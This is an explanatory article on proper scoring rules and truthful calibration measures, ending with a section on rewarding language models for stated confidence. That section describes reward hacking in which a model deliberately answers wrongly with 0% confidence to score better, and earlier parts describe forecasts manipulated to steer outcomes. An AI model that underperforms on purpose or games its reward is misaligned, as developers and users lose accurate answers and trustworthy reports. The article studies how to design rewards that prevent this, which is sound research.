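Proper scores also have a practical meaning. In the cost-loss model, a user with C/L = t protects when the forecast is above t. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm costs that user an extra t, and a missed event costs an extra 1 − t, in units of L:

$$L_t(f,y)=\begin{cases}t & \text{if } f>t \text{ and } y=0,\\ 1-t & \text{if } f<t \text{ and } y=1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

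Schervish studied in 1989 how to build scores from these threshold losses. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, practically every proper score for yes-or-no events has the form

$$S(f,y)=\int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(f,y)\,dt,$$

where w(t) is never negative and sets how much users with ratio t count. The Brier score has w(t) = 2 for everyone. If the forecast is 0.8 and the day stays dry, every user with a ratio below 0.8 has a false alarm, and the integral of 2t from 0 to 0.8 is 0.64, which is the squared error. Log loss has w(t) = 1/[t(1 − t)].

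Any such score is proper because acting on the true probability gives every user the best average result. If the forecaster believes q and reports f, users whose ratios lie between q and f take the wrong action. The score is strictly proper if it always gives those users some weight, however close f is to q.

The formula makes it possible to score probabilities that nobody can see. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) pick a random threshold for each question and find out only whether a language model's hidden probability exceeds it. Some developers let users add a constant to a model's internal score for a chosen word. With the right constant, the model answers "true" exactly when its original probability for "true" was above the threshold.

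Averaging the weighted threshold losses gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier score or log loss. For the Brier score on 1,000 questions, the random thresholds add noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.018. For log loss, the noise can be much larger if the model makes confident mistakes.

### When proper scores disagree

Proper scores weight users differently, so two of them can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters say 0.9 and 0.51. The 0.9 forecast misleads users with ratios between 0.7 and 0.9, while the 0.51 forecast misleads those with ratios between 0.51 and 0.7.

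The spherical score, one of the scores compared below, is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, divided by √(f² + (1 − f)²). Higher scores are better.

| Score | Weight on ratio t | Weight at t = 0.01, relative to t = 0.5 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Log loss | 1/[t(1 − t)] | 25 | 0.51 |
| Spherical score | (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2) | 0.36 | 0.9 |
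| Error rate | all at t = 0.5 | 0 | tie |

The error rate here is the share of forecasts that fall on the wrong side of 50%. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it scores forecasts of 0.51 and 0.9 the same.

Proper scoring rules can also rank real forecasts differently. Among the solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared, the Korean Space Weather Agency's had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, at 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean log loss was infinite, because the agency had given zero probability to something that then happened, while Dublin's was 0.587. Some researchers find an infinite penalty for a single mistake unacceptable, though others may want one if false certainty could be disastrous.

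A Murphy curve compares forecasters without relying on a single score. It plots twice the average threshold loss against the threshold t, so its height at t = 0.5 is the error rate and the area under it is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better for every user and under every proper score.

In the solar flare data, NOAA's curve was below the Korean agency's at every threshold, so the choice of score didn't affect their ranking. The Korean and Dublin curves crossed, with Dublin's forecasts better at thresholds up to about 0.3 and the Korean ones better above 0.5. With a finite sample, small gaps between the curves may be due to chance.

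Good calibration carries over between scores more easily than good refinement. Foster and Hart prove that under any bounded proper score, the miscalibration term is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier reliability term, so when the Brier term is near zero, miscalibration is small under all these scores. But refinement can improve under one score and worsen under another, which is why the Brier and spherical scores rank Foster and Hart's moderate and bold forecasters differently, even though both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

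Their ten-day example also suggests a fix. On three days, the moderate forecaster said 20% and the bold one said 50%, and it never rained. On three other days, they said 80% and 50% respectively, and it always rained. Someone who saw both forecasts could have learned to predict all ten days perfectly. Foster and Hart show that if new forecasts are calibrated within each group of days that share the same old and new forecasts, they are at least as refined as the old ones under every bounded proper score.

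### A perfect forecaster doesn't score zero

A forecaster who knows the true probability q of every event still has an expected Brier score equal to the average of q(1 − q), so the score isn't a measure of calibration. Someone who says 20% before events that happen 5% of the time is off by 15 percentage points every time but scores about 0.07, which is better than the 0.25 an honest forecaster gets on fair coin tosses.

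Analysts usually address this by reporting the parts of the score separately. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecaster's miscalibration against its resolution, with parallel lines joining points that have the same total score. In the solar flare data, Dublin's miscalibration was 0.034 and the Korean agency's was 0.007. Without miscalibration, their Brier scores would be 0.159 and 0.177, so Dublin would move ahead. This correction uses hindsight, so the improvement on new flares would probably be smaller.

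Scores on different questions aren't comparable either, because the questions differ in uncertainty. A model that chooses its own answers can even change the uncertainty by choosing different ones, which matters when developers train on the score. The best fix is to compare forecasters on the same events. For stated confidence, that means asking all the models to judge the same set of answers.

### Skill scores and the problem of the baseline

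When forecasters faced different events, analysts often use a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{Brier score of a reference forecast}}.$$

The reference forecast is usually the base rate. If the base rate ȳ comes from the same sample as the forecasts, its Brier score is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends on the outcomes being predicted. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that the skill score is then not proper.

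Suppose a forecaster knows that one of four days will be wet and two will be dry, and thinks the fourth has a 50% chance of rain. The reference score will be 0.25 if the fourth day is wet and 0.1875 if it is dry. Because the skill score divides by the reference score, an error on the fourth day counts for a third more if that day is dry. The best report for that day is therefore 3/7, or about 43%, which gives an expected skill of 0.714, compared with 0.708 for the honest 50%.

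The incentive shrinks as the sample grows, and taking the base rate from earlier data removes it. Using the sample base rate also doesn't change who ranks first on a shared set of events, because everyone's score has the same denominator.

Meteorologists call a score equitable if it gives all constant forecasts the same expected score, which might seem fair because none of them distinguishes between cases. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over cases can be equitable. For example, with a base rate of 0.3, always saying 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while always saying 0.5 scores 0.25.

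No single score means "no skill", and beating a poorly chosen constant forecast doesn't prove much. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring forecasters to beat the best possible unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score is always giving the true base rate.

### Prizes for first place reward exaggeration

A proper score encourages honesty if forecasters care about their expected score. In a contest with one prize, they care about finishing first. Witkowski and colleagues describe two people who forecast the same event, with beliefs of 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the person who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they say 95% instead, they win if the event happens, giving them an 80% chance by their own estimate.

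People do act on this incentive. After winning a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, Andrew Landgraf explained that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Changing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster could hold infinitely many beliefs, so the honest report can't be the only best one for every belief.

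Their solution is a lottery. Let Rᵢ be one minus forecaster i's squared error. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\text{average of the others' } R\right).$$

Forecasters can't affect each other's scores, so each one maximizes their chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score. In the example, the person who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 80% and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%.

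The drawback is that luck largely decides the winner. In a contest with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for two forecasters and one event, no other strictly truthful contest picks the more accurate forecaster more often, under mild conditions.

For many independent events, one proposal is to hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%, but it can do so very slowly. If two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.02, the better one wins each lottery about 51% of the time and needs nearly 7,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning the prize.

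Paying everyone according to their score is another way to reward honesty, but a large prize attracts more attention and requires fewer payments. Exaggeration may do less harm when the organizer only wants a combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages and can use honest reports.

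### When the forecast changes what happens

The proof that honesty is best assumes that the forecast doesn't change q. But a public warning about a bank could cause the run it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study such forecasts in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a report as honest if it matches the event's probability once the report has been made.

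Suppose the chance of a bank run is 15% plus half of the probability the forecaster reports. The only honest report is 30%, because 15% plus half of 30% is 30%. Its expected Brier score is 0.21. If the forecaster reports 0%, the true chance is 15% and the expected score improves to 0.15. The 0% report is wrong, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it.

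Weaker influence still causes some distortion. If the chance is 24% plus a fifth of the stated probability, the honest report is again 30%, but the best-scoring report is about 23%, which makes the true chance almost 29%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this problem in some situations. When they draw the forecast's influence at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the range. They also simulated 948 random patterns of influence on events with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best report's five probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

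When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one report can be honest. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would make that the true probability. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though announcing 90% makes a run likely.

If a forecast's influence on a yes-or-no event has a known limit, an evaluator can design a proper score that brings the forecaster's best report as close to honesty as the evaluator likes. But accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might gain millions for accuracy near 67% but only cents near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with this guarantee has the same defect, and that no proper score can offer the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes.

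Another fix changes how the forecaster learns. At each step, it reports the probability that its last forecast produced, as if the new report won't change it. In the first bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0% moves to 15%, then 22.5%, then about 26%, and approaches the honest 30%. If several reports are honest, the result depends on the starting point. In the example with honest reports at 10%, 60% and 90%, a forecaster ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The forecaster no longer chooses a future for being more predictable, but it may still end up at the worse one.

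*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete to predict what would happen under each action a decision maker might take. Each forecaster's score is relative to the others', so the scores always add up to zero. An action with a predictable result makes everyone's task easier, so steering the decision maker toward it gives nobody an advantage. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to influence the decision, and that only zero-sum competition can do so. In a toy experiment, models trained this way didn't learn to manipulate outcomes. Real forecasters might still find ways to cooperate.

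### Is AUROC an adequate substitute?

AUROC immediately exposes a constant forecaster and doesn't require the evaluator to choose bins. But it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can't show whether the stated probabilities are accurate enough to act on.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) demonstrates this with language-model agents that work through a task in several steps. At each step, the agent has an estimated probability that the task will eventually succeed. The paper applies a proper score to each estimate and takes a weighted average over the steps. In tests that included answering questions and shopping online, recalibration could change this score substantially while barely affecting measures such as AUROC. The difference matters if, for example, an agent should hand a task to a person once the chance of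 success falls below 60%.

AUROC also has no fixed weighting of users. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite David Hand's argument that AUROC can be written as an average over thresholds, with weights that depend on the forecasts. Comparing two forecasters by AUROC then means judging them by the needs of different users. Other researchers have proposed an interpretation that partly answers this criticism.

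Honest forecasts don't always get the highest expected AUROC either. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an example by Simon Byrne in which deliberately wrong probabilities have a higher expected AUROC than the true ones. A simple case with four towns shows how this can happen. A storm has a 55% chance of hitting both A and C and a 45% chance of hitting only B, while D always stays dry. The true probabilities rank A and C above B, which gives an expected AUROC of 0.70. Ranking B above A and C raises it to 0.725.

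This happens because AUROC is the share of pairs of wet and dry towns that the forecast ranks correctly. If the storm hits B, there are three pairs, and ranking B below A and C gets two of them wrong. If it hits A and C, there are four pairs, and ranking B first gets two of them wrong. Byrne also proved that reporting the true probabilities is best if forecasters know in advance how many events will happen.

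Reporting AUROC beside ECE catches both a constant forecaster and an informative one with badly wrong probabilities. But the two metrics together can still rank forecasters differently from the Brier score, even when calibration is perfect. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster says 30% on half the days and 70% on the other half. Another says 0% on ten days, 100% on ten and 50% on the rest. If both are perfectly calibrated, the first has the higher AUROC, 0.70 against 0.68, while the second has the better Brier score, 0.20 against 0.21.

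A forecaster can also game ECE and AUROC together. Suppose the forecaster who said 0.8 on 20 days and 0.2 on 80 changes these forecasts to 0.301 and 0.299. AUROC stays at 0.69 because the order is the same. With five equal-width bins, all the forecasts fall into one bin, and ECE drops from 0.02 to 0.0006. The forecasts look better by these two measures, but almost every user would now take the same action every day. The Brier score worsens from 0.172 to 0.210, almost exactly what the forecaster would get by saying 0.3 every day.

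## Can a measure of calibration alone reward honest reports?

Proper scores reward honesty, but they mix calibration with resolution and uncertainty. Since 2024, researchers have looked for a measure that isolates calibration and still gives forecasters no reason to misreport. They want it to meet three demands:

- A measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error.
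- It is complete if a calibrated forecaster's expected error shrinks to zero as the sample grows.
- It is sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's expected error doesn't shrink to zero.

The demands are hard to meet together. The Brier score isn't complete, because a forecaster who correctly says 50% before each toss of a fair coin scores 0.25 however many tosses there are. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that proper scores in general fail for this reason. The Brier score's reliability term alone doesn't help, because it is a squared version of ECE and a forecaster can lower it by merging groups.

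| Measure | Truthful | Complete | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | yes | yes | no |
| Brier score | yes | no | yes |
| Exact ECE | no | no | yes |
| Smooth calibration error | no | yes | yes |

Exact ECE isn't complete because calibrated forecasts that never repeat have a large error in any sample. Haghtalab and colleagues count it as complete, but their weaker requirement covers only perfect foresight and forecasters who always give the same probability.

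### Hiding which cases count

Forecasters can repair a bad calibration record only if they know which past errors they need to offset. Haghtalab and colleagues remove that knowledge with the subsampled smooth calibration error. This measure keeps or drops each case by a coin toss, computes the smooth calibration error on the cases kept, and averages the result over all possible selections.

In the three-day blocks with a coin-flip day, a sure dry day and a sure wet day, the strategic forecaster says 0.5 twice per block, once before a wet day and once before a dry one, so the two errors cancel. In half of the selections, the evaluator keeps only one of those two days. The remaining forecast is then off by 0.5 and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

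The honest forecaster errs only on the coin-flip day. The evaluator keeps that day half the time, and the error is again 0.5 in either direction. The net error in a block therefore has the same distribution for both forecasters. Over 300 days, each has an expected error of about 0.009 per day, so the strategic forecaster gains nothing.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the expected error of honest forecasts is at most a constant times the lowest that any strategy can achieve. For independent events, the proof compares both errors with the standard deviation of the number of events that happen. Honest forecasts have a total error of about that size. No strategy can do much better, because any forecast will sometimes miss by at least 0.5, and randomly dropping cases prevents the forecaster from making those misses cancel out.

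The theorem establishes only that such a constant exists, so misreporting could still lower a forecaster's error somewhat. The measure also gives a perfectly calibrated record, such as the strategic forecaster's here, an error above zero. Someone who knows nothing about the events can keep the total error to order √T over T events, whatever the outcomes, so a low error isn't evidence of expertise.

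### Two bins with a moving boundary

When forecasters submit everything before seeing any outcomes, exact truthfulness is possible. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* introduces the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It splits the forecasts at a boundary q, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes on each side, and squares the two totals. It then averages over every boundary from 0 to 1:

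$$\mathrm{ATB}(f,y)=\frac{1}{T^2}\int_0^1\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,f_t<q}(f_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,f_t\ge q}(f_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]dq.$$

The two towns have a 25% and a 75% chance of rain. If the forecasts are honest, the boundary falls between them half the time, and otherwise both towns share a bin. If the first town stays dry and the second gets rain, the differences between forecast and outcome are 0.25 and −0.25. They cancel in a shared bin, and in separate bins their squares add up to 0.125. The average over the two cases is 0.0625, and dividing by T² = 4 gives 0.0156.

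| Outcome in the 25% town, 75% town | Probability | ATB, honest | ATB, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry, dry | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| rain, rain | 3/16 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| dry, rain | 9/16 | 0.016 | 0 |
| rain, dry | 1/16 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Saying 50% for both towns halved the expected error under ECE, but it makes no difference under ATB. Exaggerating to 10% and 90% does worsen the score, raising the expected ATB to 0.103.

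A single fixed boundary could miss a lot of miscalibration, but moving it catches errors that cancel when it is elsewhere. The forecaster who says 0.61 and 0.69 is wrong by 0.10 in opposite directions. The boundary falls between those two forecasts 8% of the time, which gives an ATB of 0.0004 with unlimited data. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that a version with absolute values instead of squares is always between one third of and three times the distance to calibration, which makes ATB complete and sound. ATB also changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly, and a computer can calculate it quickly by sorting the forecasts and keeping running totals.

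### Why honest reports score best

The proof rests on the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. Let p_t be the true probability in case t. In any bin B, the total difference between forecasts and outcomes is the sum of the forecaster's own errors, f_t − p_t, and the effect of chance, p_t − y_t. The effect of chance averages zero, so the expected square is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(f_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(f_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t\in B}p_t(1-p_t).$$

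Each case belongs to exactly one bin, so adding up the bins gives the same total variance wherever the boundary is. Averaging over boundaries then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ATB}(f,y)]=\mathrm{ATB}(f,p)+\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t).$$

The first term is the error measured against the true probabilities, and honest forecasts make it zero. The second term doesn't depend on the forecasts. For the two towns it is (0.1875 + 0.1875)/4 = 0.094, as in the table.

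A forecaster gains nothing by changing which cases share a bin, because rearranging the bins leaves the second term unchanged. The same proof works for any binning rule that uses the forecasts but not the outcomes.

This argument fails for ordinary squared ECE, which divides each bin's squared total by the number of cases in the bin. Chance then adds roughly the same amount for every bin, whatever its size. An honest forecaster whose forecasts fill five bins therefore expects about five times as much error from chance as a forecaster who puts every forecast in one bin.

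Equal-mass bins, also called quantile bins, solve this problem because every bin has the same divisor, which the forecaster can't change. The evaluator has to break ties at random, so that the forecasts of someone who always says 0.5 are still spread over all the bins. Hartline, Hu and Wu suggest using about T^(1/3) bins, or ten for 1,000 cases, which makes the measure complete and sound as well as truthful.

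### How much does honesty pay?

The two towns' forecasts tied, which suggests that the reward for information may be small. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that honest reporting is strictly best when the cases are a random sample, but the size of its advantage also matters. The following derivation starts from one of their lemmas.

Suppose a forecaster is calibrated and the T cases are independent random draws. There is then no systematic error in any bin, so only chance contributes to the expected ATB. Its contribution is the average of f(1 − f), divided by T. For a calibrated forecaster, the average of f(1 − f) is the expected Brier score, so

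$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ATB}]=\frac{\text{expected Brier score}}{T}.$$

Honest forecasts beat the base rate on expected Brier score by the resolution, so their advantage under ATB is

$$\frac{\text{resolution}}{T}.$$

Suppose we now draw 1,000 towns at random, with chances of rain uniform between 1/3 and 2/3. The honest forecaster's resolution is 1/108, or about 0.0093. The last column below shows the standard deviation, over repeated samples, of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on the same towns.

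| Measure | Honest | Always 0.5 | Expected gap | Noise in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATB | 0.000241 | 0.000250 | 0.000009 | 0.0001 |
| Squared ECE, ten quantile bins | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.00009 | 0.001 |
| Brier score | 0.241 | 0.250 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The gap is about three times the noise under the Brier score, but under ATB the noise is about 11 times the gap, so either forecaster could easily come out ahead. An evaluator using ATB would need about 500 separate batches of 1,000 towns for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

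Scoring more towns at once doesn't help ATB, because the gap and the noise both shrink in proportion to 1/T. With quantile bins, the ratio of gap to noise improves slowly if the number of bins grows with the sample. In the extreme case of one town per bin, squared ECE becomes the Brier score, which rewards information well but isn't complete.

ATB removes the reward for hiding information, which was large under ECE in this example. But training a model on ATB alone would provide almost no reward for more informative forecasts.

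### More than two outcomes

The same proof extends to classifiers. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* calculates the squared bin error for each class and averages the results, which keeps the measure truthful.

Scoring only the confidence in the top class causes a new problem, because the forecaster can choose which class is scored. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A forecaster who reports 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 makes the second class the top one, and its reported confidence equals its true probability. The variance due to chance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the honest report, so naming the less likely class lowers the expected error.

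The paper fixes this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of cases, T. In the example, the honest report then contributes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 and the dishonest one 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84, before dividing by T². The correction is at most 1/T, so it becomes negligible in large samples.

The researchers also prove that, under a truthful measure, a calibrated forecaster never has a larger expected error than a less informative calibrated forecaster. This may make rankings more stable. They compared versions of an image classifier from different stages of training, using either five bins or 2,000. Changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between calibration and predictive quality under the usual confidence error, but not under the truthful measures.

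### Forecasts made one at a time

ATB's proof fails if forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast, because their later forecasts can then depend on those outcomes. In August 2026, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proved that no measure can be truthful, complete and sound in this setting, even if the events are independent.

Suppose there are 20 days. The first ten each have a 50% chance of rain, and the last ten are certain to have rain. An honest forecaster says 50% ten times and then 100% ten times. There is one chance in 1,024 that the first ten days all stay dry. If they do, the forecaster will have said 50% ten times without any rain, and will look badly miscalibrated despite being honest.

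If that happens, a strategic forecaster can keep saying 50% on the wet days. The record then has 20 forecasts of 50%, half of them followed by rain, so it is perfectly calibrated and has an ATB of zero, compared with 0.0625 for the honest record. A forecaster who misreports only in this case therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

With enough days, any complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the days must prefer the strategic record in this rare case. Measures that consider the order need a longer argument, which compares two ways of forecasting a series of coin flips:

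- Record A says 50% every day, which is calibrated.
- Record B says 50% before each dry day and 100% before each wet day, which is miscalibrated because it never rains after a forecast of 50%.

For a long enough series, a complete and sound measure must give B a higher expected error than A. A can be changed into B one day at a time, and at least one of these changes must raise the expected error. That change replaces a forecast of 50% with 100% on a single day, and only if that day is wet. So there must be some history after which forecasting 50% before a wet day scores better than forecasting 100%.

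The proof then uses a forecasting problem in which that history can happen by chance and the next day is sure to be wet. An honest forecaster has to say 100%, but saying 50% gives a lower expected error.

The guaranteed gain is tiny because the history may be extremely unlikely. For 20 days, the proof guarantees only about one five-millionth of the difference between the expected errors of A and B. The proof therefore doesn't rule out measures that are very nearly truthful.

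The paper constructs one from the smooth calibration error in two steps. It subtracts a small allowance for chance, setting any negative result to zero, and then adds a small multiple of the Brier score:

$$\max\bigl(\text{smooth calibration error}-T^{-\alpha},\,0\bigr)+T^{-\alpha}\times\text{Brier score},$$

where α is between 0 and 1/2. After the first step, honest forecasters almost always have an error of zero, so there is hardly anything to gain by misreporting. But a strategic forecaster could still have a much smaller error in relative terms, if both errors are tiny. Adding the Brier score prevents this, since nobody can get an expected Brier score below the honest one. In the long run, the honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the best possible one by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. This is a much stronger guarantee than the unspecified constant for the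 subsampled measure.

This measure also rewards information much more than ATB does. If two forecasters' smooth calibration errors are both below the allowance, only their Brier scores separate them. But the allowance can hide serious miscalibration. The forecaster who says 0.61 and 0.69 has a smooth calibration error of only 0.004, and with α = 1/4 the allowance falls below that only after about four billion forecasts. A larger α lowers the allowance sooner but weakens the guarantee of truthfulness.

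### U-calibration and the incentive to hedge

Some researchers measure calibration by its effect on users' decisions. One example is U-calibration error, the most that any user could have gained by using the best single probability instead of the forecasts. Keeping this error low protects every user from doing much worse than they would have with that probability, but it doesn't always encourage honest forecasts.

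Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that a measure of calibration alone can reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Suppose 100 days have a 20% chance of rain and another 100 have an 80% chance. Protection costs a user C per day, and rain on an unprotected day costs L. If the forecaster honestly reports 20% for the first 100 days, a user with C/L = 0.21 leaves them unprotected. If 24 of those days turn out wet, the user loses 24L. Protecting on all 100 would have cost 21L, so the user's regret is 3L.

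A strategic forecaster says 40% and 60% instead. Only users with C/L of at least 0.4 skip protection on the first 100 days, and they would regret it only if more than 40 of those days were wet. Forty is five standard deviations above the expected 20. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the other 100 days, so the U-calibration error is almost always zero.

But this hedging harms some users. Someone with C/L = 0.3 who follows the honest forecasts expects to lose 20L on the drier days and pay 30L for protection on the wetter ones, 50L in total. With the hedged forecasts, they protect every day and pay 60L. U-calibration doesn't count the extra 10L, because they would also have protected every day if given the best single probability.

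Scoring a random half of the cases doesn't remove this incentive. More generally, Qiao and Zhao also prove that no complete measure that limits every user's regret can be truthful when the true probabilities may depend on earlier outcomes.

Their example keeps the chance of rain between 49% and 51%, starting at 50%. After a wet day, the next chance is halfway between the current one and the top of the range, and the current chance becomes the new bottom. After a dry day, the next chance is halfway between the current one and the bottom, and the current chance becomes the new top. The chances converge on a final value, which is higher than the chance on every wet day and lower than the chance on every dry day.

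A user whose threshold is that final value would therefore make the wrong decision every day by following honest forecasts. A constant forecast of 50% would avoid most of this regret, since about half the days are wet. A measure that limits every user's regret must penalize the honest forecasts heavily, but a complete measure can't penalize the constant forecast much.

The example depends on tiny differences in probability, so random variation in the true chances largely removes the conflict. For this setting, Qiao and Zhao propose a measure that takes random selections of the cases, adds up the errors in each selection from the lowest forecast upward, and averages the largest running totals. The measure limits every user's regret and is nearly truthful. For independent events, it is truthful up to a constant factor even without random variation in the true chances.

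### Can a sample show how much users might lose?

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) concentrate on two other properties in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. They call a measure actionable if it limits how much users could gain by switching each of their actions to a better one, and testable if a sample gives a good estimate of it.

Calibration decision loss, a version of maximum swap regret, is the largest such gain when payoffs range from 0 to 1. It is actionable by definition but not testable. In the example with towns whose chances of rain run from 1/3 to 2/3, honest forecasts never repeat, so a user with hindsight could have chosen the right action for every case. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, even though the true loss is zero.

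Bairaktari and colleagues solve this by having users round the forecast to a grid, such as multiples of 1/16, before they act, so that they don't respond to every tiny difference. The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds each forecast randomly up or down so that its average stays the same, then approximates the largest loss any user could suffer. It uses a finer grid when that loss is small and a coarser one when it is large.

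If the measure is computed on the whole population, users who round their forecasts in the same way lose at most four times the measured value. The table compares how quickly chance errors shrink for calibrated forecasters, ignoring constants.

| Measure | Which losses it limits | Error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | All | Doesn't shrink |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | All, if users respond suitably | T^(−1/4) |
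| Binned ECE | All, if users round | T^(−1/3) |
| Largest running total | Only those fixable without reordering the forecasts | T^(−1/2) |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | All, if users round | T^(−1/2) log T |

The new measure is close to the best possible, because no measure that limits all these losses can have a chance error that shrinks faster than T^(−1/2). But always forecasting the base rate still gives a true loss of zero, because users are compared only with others who see the same forecasts.

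In most experimental settings, the new measure varied less from sample to sample than the alternatives. Unlike the largest running total, it also tracked users' losses when the best correction would have changed the order of the forecasts.

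## What happens when language models are trained on confidence rewards?

A weather forecaster can't control whether it rains, but a language model that states confidence in its own answers also produces those answers. It can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and be perfectly calibrated. A reward for accurate confidence can therefore teach a model to make mistakes on purpose.

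Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The most common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't penalize a model for always claiming to be certain, so researchers have tried adding a proper score for the model's stated confidence.

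If the reward is just the negative Brier score, a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly earns −0.21 on average by making an honest attempt and reporting 30% confidence. It does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two rewards by adding 1 for a correct answer and subtracting the squared error of the confidence. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. An honest attempt with a chance p of being right now earns

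$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which is 0.09 for the 30% question. Trying pays, and an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. But if log loss replaces the squared error, the honest attempt earns 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31, and the deliberate mistake wins again.

| Reward | Honest attempt at 30% | Deliberate error, 0% confidence | When an honest attempt pays |
|---|---|---|---|
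| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0 | Always |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | 0 | Never |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0 | Always |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0 | Above a 50% chance |
| Correctness and log loss | −0.31 | 0 | Above a 65% chance |

Once the model has settled on an answer, every reward in the table that scores confidence gives it the highest expected reward for reporting its confidence honestly. These rewards differ in which answer they encourage the model to choose.

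### When does a reward favor the best answer?

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly in order to look calibrated, and they count a refusal to answer as wrong. In their main theorem, they state which rewards rule out this kind of hacking.

Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model that is honest about its chance c of being right expects to earn

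$$V(c)=c\,f(c)+(1-c)\,g(c).$$

As c rises, V changes at the rate

$$V'(c)=f(c)-g(c)+\bigl[c\,f'(c)+(1-c)\,g'(c)\bigr].$$

The bracket is zero for any smooth proper score, so a better answer earns more whenever f(c) is greater than g(c). Higher confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, so the gap between the two rewards is smallest near zero confidence. The reward is therefore safe from hacking if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there.

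RLCR only just meets the condition, because at zero confidence a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. Any heavier weight on the Brier score breaks the condition. Doubling it, for example, creates an incentive to fail on questions the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. With log loss, a right answer at zero confidence earns minus infinity, so Damani and colleagues conclude that no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough to meet the condition.

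Limiting the allowed confidence solves the problem for log loss. If the model can't report a confidence below 1/203 (about 0.5%), the reward is safe as long as log loss has a weight of at most 1/ln 202 (about 0.19).

### What did RLCR achieve?

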